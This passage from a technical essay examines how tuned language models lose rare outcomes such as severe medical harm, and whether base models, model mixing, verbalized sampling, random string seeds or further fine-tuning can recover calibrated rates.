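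It is unclear how much of this bias survives in a large model. Most measurements concern the colours of objects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text mentions colour less often for objects that have one typical colour, and proposed that models inherit this gap. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including GPT-3, for typical colours and concluded that they can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. From a few plain statements, a model can learn that bananas are yellow, but to learn that 1% of stomach aches end badly, it would need statistics from medical sources, and it would then have to apply them while writing a story in another style.

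The wording of the prompt probably matters for the same reason. The base model is more likely to describe a disaster if the prompt opens like a published case report, because journals publish unusual cases, and a recovery if it opens like a health leaflet. The model could accurately reflect how often each outcome appears in both kinds of document and still not give a usable rate for patients.

### Keeping a base model on the task

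A base model continues a document, so the user has to write one whose natural continuation is a rollout. West and Potts had to reword their instructions for the base models. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no examples and often got unformatted or nonsensical text, but they still got correct solutions with enough attempts. Bansal and colleagues showed their base models eight worked examples before each question because the models could not reliably follow instructions.

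Examples in the prompt can misrepresent how often a rare outcome occurs. With eight example stories, either none ends in severe harm or at least 12.5% do, and a model that continues the pattern may copy the rate in the examples. Showing the true rate of 1% would take 100 stories.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured how much quality is lost by sampling from the base model instead of the tuned one. For each open-ended chat prompt, they sampled ten answers from each model. On average, the ten answers from Llama-3-8B had 8.13 distinct meanings, and those from its tuned version had 2.58. A reward model scored the quality of the base answers at 1.28 and of the tuned answers at 7.62. Some of the base model's answers presumably differed only because they went off topic in different ways.

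A search for severe harm would need fewer rollouts from a base model with the true rate of severe harm than from the sharpened simulator, as long as more than about 1.2% of the base model's rollouts were usable. Someone would have to pick out the usable ones. At 1.2%, they would discard about 80 rollouts for each one kept.

Users of the most capable models can seldom sample from the base model, because leading developers rarely release base weights. West and Potts note that the vast majority of users deal only with tuned models. The experiments described here use Llama, Qwen, Olmo and other models with public weights. A user who switches to one of these gains variety but may lose medical knowledge, and a simulator that knows less can make new errors about how likely each outcome is.

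### Mixing the two models

If both the base model and the tuned model are available, a program can combine them while generating text. Wang and colleagues' method, BACo, chooses one of the two models for each token. In its best version, the tuned model writes the next token if its own first choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes the token if it is unsure, meaning that the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold. If it isn't unsure, the tuned model writes the token. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text. The program switches models only between words, because switching partway through a word could garble it.

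Wang and colleagues tested BACo on instructions, conversation and stories, and reported a joint gain of 21.3% in variety and quality. Four human judges found its answers more varied than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64% on another, and rated them higher for quality. Its stories had more varied turning points, which is closer to what a simulation needs than varied wording. At high thresholds, some texts ended too early.

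The threshold rule could fail on the medical example, however. Suppose a single token determines the outcome, and the base model gives "no harm" a 90% probability. With any threshold below 0.9, BACo counts the base model as confident and takes that token from the tuned model, which almost never picks severe harm. With a threshold above 0.9, the token comes from the base model, but so does most of the rest of the text. Wang and colleagues found that the base model contributes most at the start of a text, whereas an illness may worsen near the end. They state that BACo is meant for open-ended writing and not for high-stakes uses.

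Conformative decoding, from Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, blends the two models at every token. It averages their log probabilities, which gives:

p(token) ∝ √(p_tuned(token) × p_base(token))

If the base model gives each outcome its true probability and the tuned model has sharpened those probabilities with γ = 2, the blend gives severe harm a probability of about 0.11%, which is nine times the tuned model's rate and a ninth of the true rate. But Peeperkorn and colleagues first apply top-p filtering at 0.95 to the tuned model and blend only the tokens that remain. In this example, only recovery passes the filter, so the base model has no influence on the outcome. They also tried blending before filtering, which gave more variety but often produced poor text.

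Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on 53 story prompts with five pairs of models. To keep the base models writing stories, they began each sample with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story. Variety among stories for the same prompt rose significantly for four of the five pairs and did not rise for Llama 3.1 8B. They call the gains modest.

Neither test counted how often a rare outcome appeared. *ProxyThinker* (2025) comes closer, because it measured repeated attempts at visual mathematics problems, using another method that combines models during generation. With two or more attempts, the combined models scored between the trained model and the starting model, which was already tuned, so the method recovered only part of the lost coverage.

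A mixture can also come close to the right rate by accident. If a base model writes severe harm 27% of the time because of reporting bias, and a tuned model writes it 0.012% of the time, a mixture of the two can produce it about 0.8% of the time. That is close to the true rate of 1% only because two large errors cancel, and the user would need records of real patients to find that out.

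## Whether asking for a distribution in words brings rare outcomes back

Someone who can use only a tuned model can ask it for several possible outcomes at once, with a probability for each, instead of drawing one rollout at a time. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes this method under that name. The method needs no access to weights or token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot.

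### The prompt

In the standard version, the user asks for a set number of responses, often five, each with an estimated probability between 0 and 1. In one variant, the model reasons step by step before it writes the list. In another, the user asks for more responses in later turns of the same conversation. The user can also ask only for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 10%.

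For the medical example, the prompt might be:

> A chatbot told a patient with a stomach ache to treat it at home for a week. Describe five different ways the next month could go, in about 100 words each. Label each one as no harm, minor harm or severe harm. Give each a number from 0 to 1 for the share of such patients whose month would go roughly that way. Also give the share that none of the five covers, so that the numbers add up to 1.

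The last two sentences differ from the standard prompt, in which the user asks for the probability of the response itself. The literal probability of any exact text this long is tiny, so a label of 0.15 on a poem must refer to something broader, perhaps a type of poem, and the user can't tell what. The user could at least check a share of patients against medical records.

If the probabilities of the five stories add up to 0.96 and the user rescales them to 1, the result leaves out the other 4%, which may contain the severe cases.

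### Why the request changes the answer

The argument for the method assumes a fully collapsed model, one that always gives its most likely response to a prompt. It tells the most typical coffee joke every time it is asked for one. When asked for five, it writes the most typical list of five, and picking from that list at random gives each joke a one-in-five chance. If the model also writes a probability for each joke, software can pick jokes in proportion to those probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* proves that asking for probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, whereas asking for a plain list can at best give every item the same chance.

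This proof shows that a suitable answer exists, but not that any model will write it. The answer it constructs lists every possible text with its base-model probability, while a list of five leaves out nearly all of those texts. The paper also shows that if every number is within some margin of the base model's probability, the resulting distribution is within that margin too. But the margin is in percentage points, so an error of two points, which is trivial for an outcome at 90%, could put an outcome at 1% anywhere between 0% and 3%.

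The proof also takes the base model as its target. If reporting bias leads the base model to write severe harm 27% of the time, a perfect answer by this standard would be 27%. In practice, a model asked about the share of patients might be more accurate, because it could draw on medical statistics in its training data rather than on how often stories end in severe harm, but the proof doesn't cover that possibility.

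### How much variety the prompt adds

The main experiments used up to ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers. For each task, the researchers used 100 prompts and collected 30 poems, stories or jokes per prompt. Methods that used lists asked for five per request. The average embedding distance between responses was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large with verbalized sampling as when the model was asked for one response at a time.

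They also tested a plain list with no probabilities. The table averages their published results over the models. Its last row comes from 40 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", and gives the percentage of known answers that appeared at least once in 100 responses:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding distance × 100 | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
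| Stories, embedding distance × 100 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding distance × 100 | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Questions, % of answers found | 10 | 64 | 67 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for most of the improvement, 59% on stories and 95% on the questions, and asking for probabilities adds the rest. The probabilities made more difference when people rated the stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories at 2.74 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with probabilities. For jokes, most of the increase came from the list, with ratings of 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

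With this prompt, average quality scores from a Claude model acting as judge fell by about one point out of 100 for poems and about three for stories, though one Llama model's poems fell by seven. The larger GPT and Gemini models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the prompt as their smaller versions did. On poems, the prompt gave a better balance of variety and quality than the other prompts at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4.

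The researchers measured how much of the base model's variety the prompt recovers by running the poem task on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models and the Llama base model they come from. The base model scored 45.4. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30 throughout tuning. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary prompt. This is the best evidence that a prompt can recover much of the variety after tuning. But it covers only poems and one family of models, and embedding distance can't measure whether the varied poems are the ones the base model would have written.

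A test in the paper's appendix is closer to a search for one particular outcome. The researchers asked 300 short factual questions, many of them hard, and allowed five answers to each. At least one of the five was right for 43.0% of the questions when the model answered one at a time, 43.8% with a plain list and 44.8% with verbalized sampling. Reasoning first raised the figure more, to 47.3% without the list and 48.5% with it. So the prompt barely helped models find answers they had been missing. A model can't list a fact it never learned, such as the year a nightclub burned down. The prompt should help more with outcomes the model knows but doesn't write, such as a burst appendix, which most models have surely learned about.

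### Setting a ceiling on probability

The ceiling gives the user some control over variety. In the writing tasks, lowering the ceiling in steps from 1 to 0.001 generally increased variety. On the questions with many right answers, GPT-4.1 found the most answers with a ceiling of about 0.1 and slightly fewer at 0.01. Below 0.01, models often returned nothing. The share of correct answers also declined as the ceiling fell, so some of the extra variety came from mistakes.

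In the medical example, if the model applied a probability ceiling of 0.05 to outcomes, it would rule out recovery and minor harm. The user would then get severe cases, but only because they had in effect asked for them. If the model applied the ceiling to individual stories, it would rule out nothing, because every exact story has a probability far below 0.05.

### Conversations that end in a donation

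One of the experiments comes closer to a rollout because it simulates a whole conversation with a measurable result. In the original study with people, one participant tried to persuade another to donate part of a two-dollar payment to the charity Save the Children. To simulate 200 of these conversations, GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and the model under test was given a persona and played the other participant. At each turn, the tested model listed several possible replies with probabilities, and software picked one to continue the conversation.

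The researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, where 0 is a perfect match. Averaged over nine models, the gap was 0.39 when the model gave one reply at a time and 0.29 when it gave a plain list. The gap was 0.25 when the software picked among five replies in proportion to their stated probabilities, and 0.20 when the model decided how many replies to list and the software picked among them with equal probability. For a small Llama model trained on the human side of other conversations, the gap was 0.12.

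Verbalized sampling brought the overall spread of donations much closer to the human one. It hardly improved the match within each conversation, where the average difference between the simulated and real donation fell only from 0.65 to 0.63. The gap between the overall simulated and human distributions is also a poor measure of how well a simulator reproduces rare outcomes, because it could be just 0.01 for a simulator that never produced an outcome with a true chance of 1% and was otherwise right.

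For all nine models, picking replies with equal chances worked better than picking them by their stated probabilities. Accurate probabilities should have helped, but this is only weak evidence that the stated ones were inaccurate, because the two versions also differed in who set the number of replies.

The same design would suit a medical rollout. At each stage of the illness, the model would list the possible next events with their probabilities, and software would pick one. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, so errors multiply too. If the model assigns each of the three steps leading to severe harm half its true probability, the whole path gets an eighth of its true probability.

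### Lists compared with lists

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because they found it similar to, or worse than, simply asking for every possible answer. They score a set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach. They ran the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on GPT-4o, with the instruction either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. These are the scores for 50 answers, as percentages:

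| Questions and model | User's message: list | User's message: with probabilities | System prompt: list | System prompt: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers, Llama | 88.6 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Fixed set of answers, GPT-4o | 89.8 | 84.3 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

In the user's message, adding probabilities lowered the score in three of four cases. In the system prompt, it raised the score in three and left the fourth unchanged. The position of the instruction made a bigger difference than the probabilities did. The test covered only two models, both now old, so it doesn't overturn the results in *Verbalized Sampling*. The two papers' results mostly agree when one compares lists with probabilities to lists without them. Asking for several answers at once helps a great deal,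 and also asking for probabilities helps a little or not at all.

Liu and colleagues also found that later answers in a list were worse on average than earlier ones and varied more in quality. On one set of open-ended questions, a randomly chosen model's answers were about two thirds shorter in a full list than when it wrote them one at a time. A shortened rollout may leave out the steps that would explain how the harm came about, such as the patient ignoring a fever.

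### A list is not a set of independent draws

A model writing the fourth item in a list has the first three in its context and usually avoids repeating them. This helps in finding rare outcomes. Once a list includes a quick recovery and a slow one, a third story has to differ from both, and a burst appendix is one of the obvious options. At the true rate, it takes 299 independent rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one severe case, whereas the first list might include one.

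The same habit makes any estimate based on counting unreliable. At a true rate of 1%, about 4.9% of lists of five independent rollouts would contain a severe case. If a model puts one in every list for variety, counting would give an estimated rate of 20%. Conversely, suppose 20 lists of five contain no severe case. If these were 100 independent rollouts, the rule of three would put the model's rate below 3%, but that bound is meaningless if a collapsed model wrote nearly the same list 20 times, as it may have.

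A model's simulated die rolls can be spread evenly across the six faces and still not behave like real rolls. In *Verbalized Sampling*, models simulated 600 rolls, five per request where the method used lists. The KL divergence from a fair die was 0.93 for single rolls, 0.06 for plain lists and 0.03 for lists with probabilities. But a model can even out the counts by avoiding repeats within each list, as tuned models did in the number sequences that West and Potts studied. Five rolls of a fair die contain no repeats only about 9% of the time, so one would also have to count the repeats to show that the rolls are realistic.

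### Whether a label of 1% means 1%

Since counting doesn't work, an estimate from verbalized sampling has to rely on the stated probabilities, which are probably more accurate than the model's own samples. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe how opinions are distributed in a group more accurately than they simulate the group's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* makes a similar point in its title.

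However, a stated distribution can be more accurate than the samples and still be inaccurate. On SimBench, where tuned models also stated percentages, even the best model was far from a perfect match.

*Verbalized Sampling* checks stated probabilities on one question. The researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to name all the US states with a probability for each, and averaged the numbers over ten trials. They compared these averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents, which stood in for the models' pretraining data. The stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.12 to 0.13 from the RedPajama frequencies. The divergence was 0.44 for a plain list, which names each state once, and about 15 or 16 for single answers, because they left out most states.

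The match is impressive, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept. But mentions of states on the web are not quite the same as answers to "Name a US state", and the test includes no rare, unpleasant outcomes. A divergence of 0.12 also allows large errors about rare outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the last is severe harm. If a model gives severe harm a 0.001% chance and divides the rest between the other two in the right proportion, it understates severe harm a thousandfold. Yet the divergence is only 0.06 measured from the true chances, or 0.01 measured from the model's.

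Tests of different wordings also suggest that the numbers matter less than the request for a list. The researchers tried seven definitions of the number, including a percentage, a rating of how typical the response is, and perplexity, which is lower for more expected text. All of them increased the variety of poems, and none was clearly the best. If asking for a probability or a perplexity makes little difference, the gain in variety is weak evidence that the model can estimate either accurately.

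None of these experiments tests whether small probabilities are calibrated. The factual questions could have been used for this, since each guess came with a probability, but the paper reports only how often the top guess or any of the five was right. Testing the medical simulator would require collecting many situations in which the model gave some outcome a 1% chance, then counting how often that outcome happened. If the 1% figure is accurate, the outcome should happen in about ten of 1,000 such situations, give or take three. A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish 1% from 3%, but not from 1.5%.

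Until someone does this, a label of 1% may mean little more than "rare". A person who wanted to say that severe harm was unlikely might equally write 0.1% or 5%. With the made-up harm values used throughout, and minor harm kept at 9%, labels of 0.1%, 1% and 5% give expected harms of 0.19, 1.09 and 5.09. The choice of label could decide whether the advice looks safe, and nothing in the list shows which label is right.

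The probabilities a model states for its outputs can't be used as the proposal probabilities in importance sampling. The weights require the model's actual probability of generating a text, and a stated probability is only more text the model has generated.

### Can a prompt undo a change in the weights?

These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that collapse lies in the weights and that changes at inference can't fix it. But they tested removing the written reasoning before the answer and did not ask for a list or for probabilities, so their experiments don't rule out a gain from verbalized sampling.

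The two findings are compatible. Tuning can alter the weights so that a request for one story nearly always produces the same story, while a different request still produces others. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues found that models that almost never chose one side of a question could still argue for it in prose. The prompt then avoids the collapse without reversing it in the weights. In the Tülu test, the prompt also recovered only two thirds of the base model's variety, and Karouzos and colleagues may be right about the remaining third. A direct test would be to run the prompt on their Olmo 3 models and count outcomes as well as measure embedding distance.

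### Randomness from a string

If a model can describe a distribution but not sample from it, one remedy is to supply the randomness separately. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), Misaki and Akiba have the model write a random string of characters and then compute its choice from it. For the medical example, the model might turn the characters into numbers, add them up and take the last two digits. Totals ending in 00 to 89 would mean no harm, 90 to 98 minor harm, and 99 severe harm.

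Baldelli and colleagues compared this method with their own and found that it improves sampling when a model follows the steps reliably. They also found that it is brittle, depends on the model and takes more computation, since every sample requires a string and some reasoning. The string supplies only randomness, so someone still has to decide how likely each outcome should be, for example that only 99 means severe harm, rather than 95 to 99. Once those probabilities are written down, an ordinary random number generator can sample from them exactly with almost no computation, and the model only needs to write the story for the outcome drawn.

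### Training for faithful sampling, and the opposite error

The other remedy is to change the weights again. Baldelli and colleagues' training on mathematical distributions also affected requests in plain language. When asked for a random weekday, a Qwen model answered Wednesday about 80% of the time before training and about 40% after, which is still nearly three times too often. The total probability a Gemma model gave to four cities fell from 74% to 15% or 24%, depending on the training method. The main drawback was a lower score on school mathematics. The ideal in both examples is an even spread, but a simulator that learned to spread its answers more evenly whenever a prompt asked for a random outcome could produce far too many severe cases.

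Researchers call this opposite error over-dispersion. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures both errors by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is Σ pᵢ² for a distribution with probabilities pᵢ. The ratio of the model's chance to the human one is above 1 if the model is too narrow and below 1 if it is too varied. In the medical example, the true chance of a match is 0.90² + 0.09² + 0.01² = 0.818. A list that named each outcome once, with equal probabilities, would have a 0.333 chance of a match and a ratio of 0.41, so it would be heavily over-dispersed.

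The researchers tested four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started closest to the human level. The researchers also tested the models on programming problems, comparing programs by structure rather than by exact match. There the two Gemma models were too narrow and the two Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios as low as 0.74. So even without a special prompt, a tuned model's outputs aren't always too narrow.

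Further training on real people's survey answers brought the median ratio within 10% of 1 for every model and survey when it used more than about 3,000 examples. Training on small amounts of data could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the model that had started closest to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.22 before it recovered. On the programming problems, training moved the models' ratios towards 1, whether they had started above or below it.

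They also prove that the gap between the model's coincidence figure and the human one can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that closely matches the real distribution must therefore have about the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety and still miss rare outcomes. For example, a simulator that wrote no harm 89.9% of the time, minor harm 10.1% and severe harm never would have a ratio of 1.

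Of these methods, only training on real outcomes could teach a model the rate of severe harm, rather than how to sample from a rate it already has. As with choosing a temperature from patient records, this would be worth doing only if the result carried over to advice that nobody has followed yet. The survey experiments tested whether results carried over to new respondents, but not to new kinds of events.
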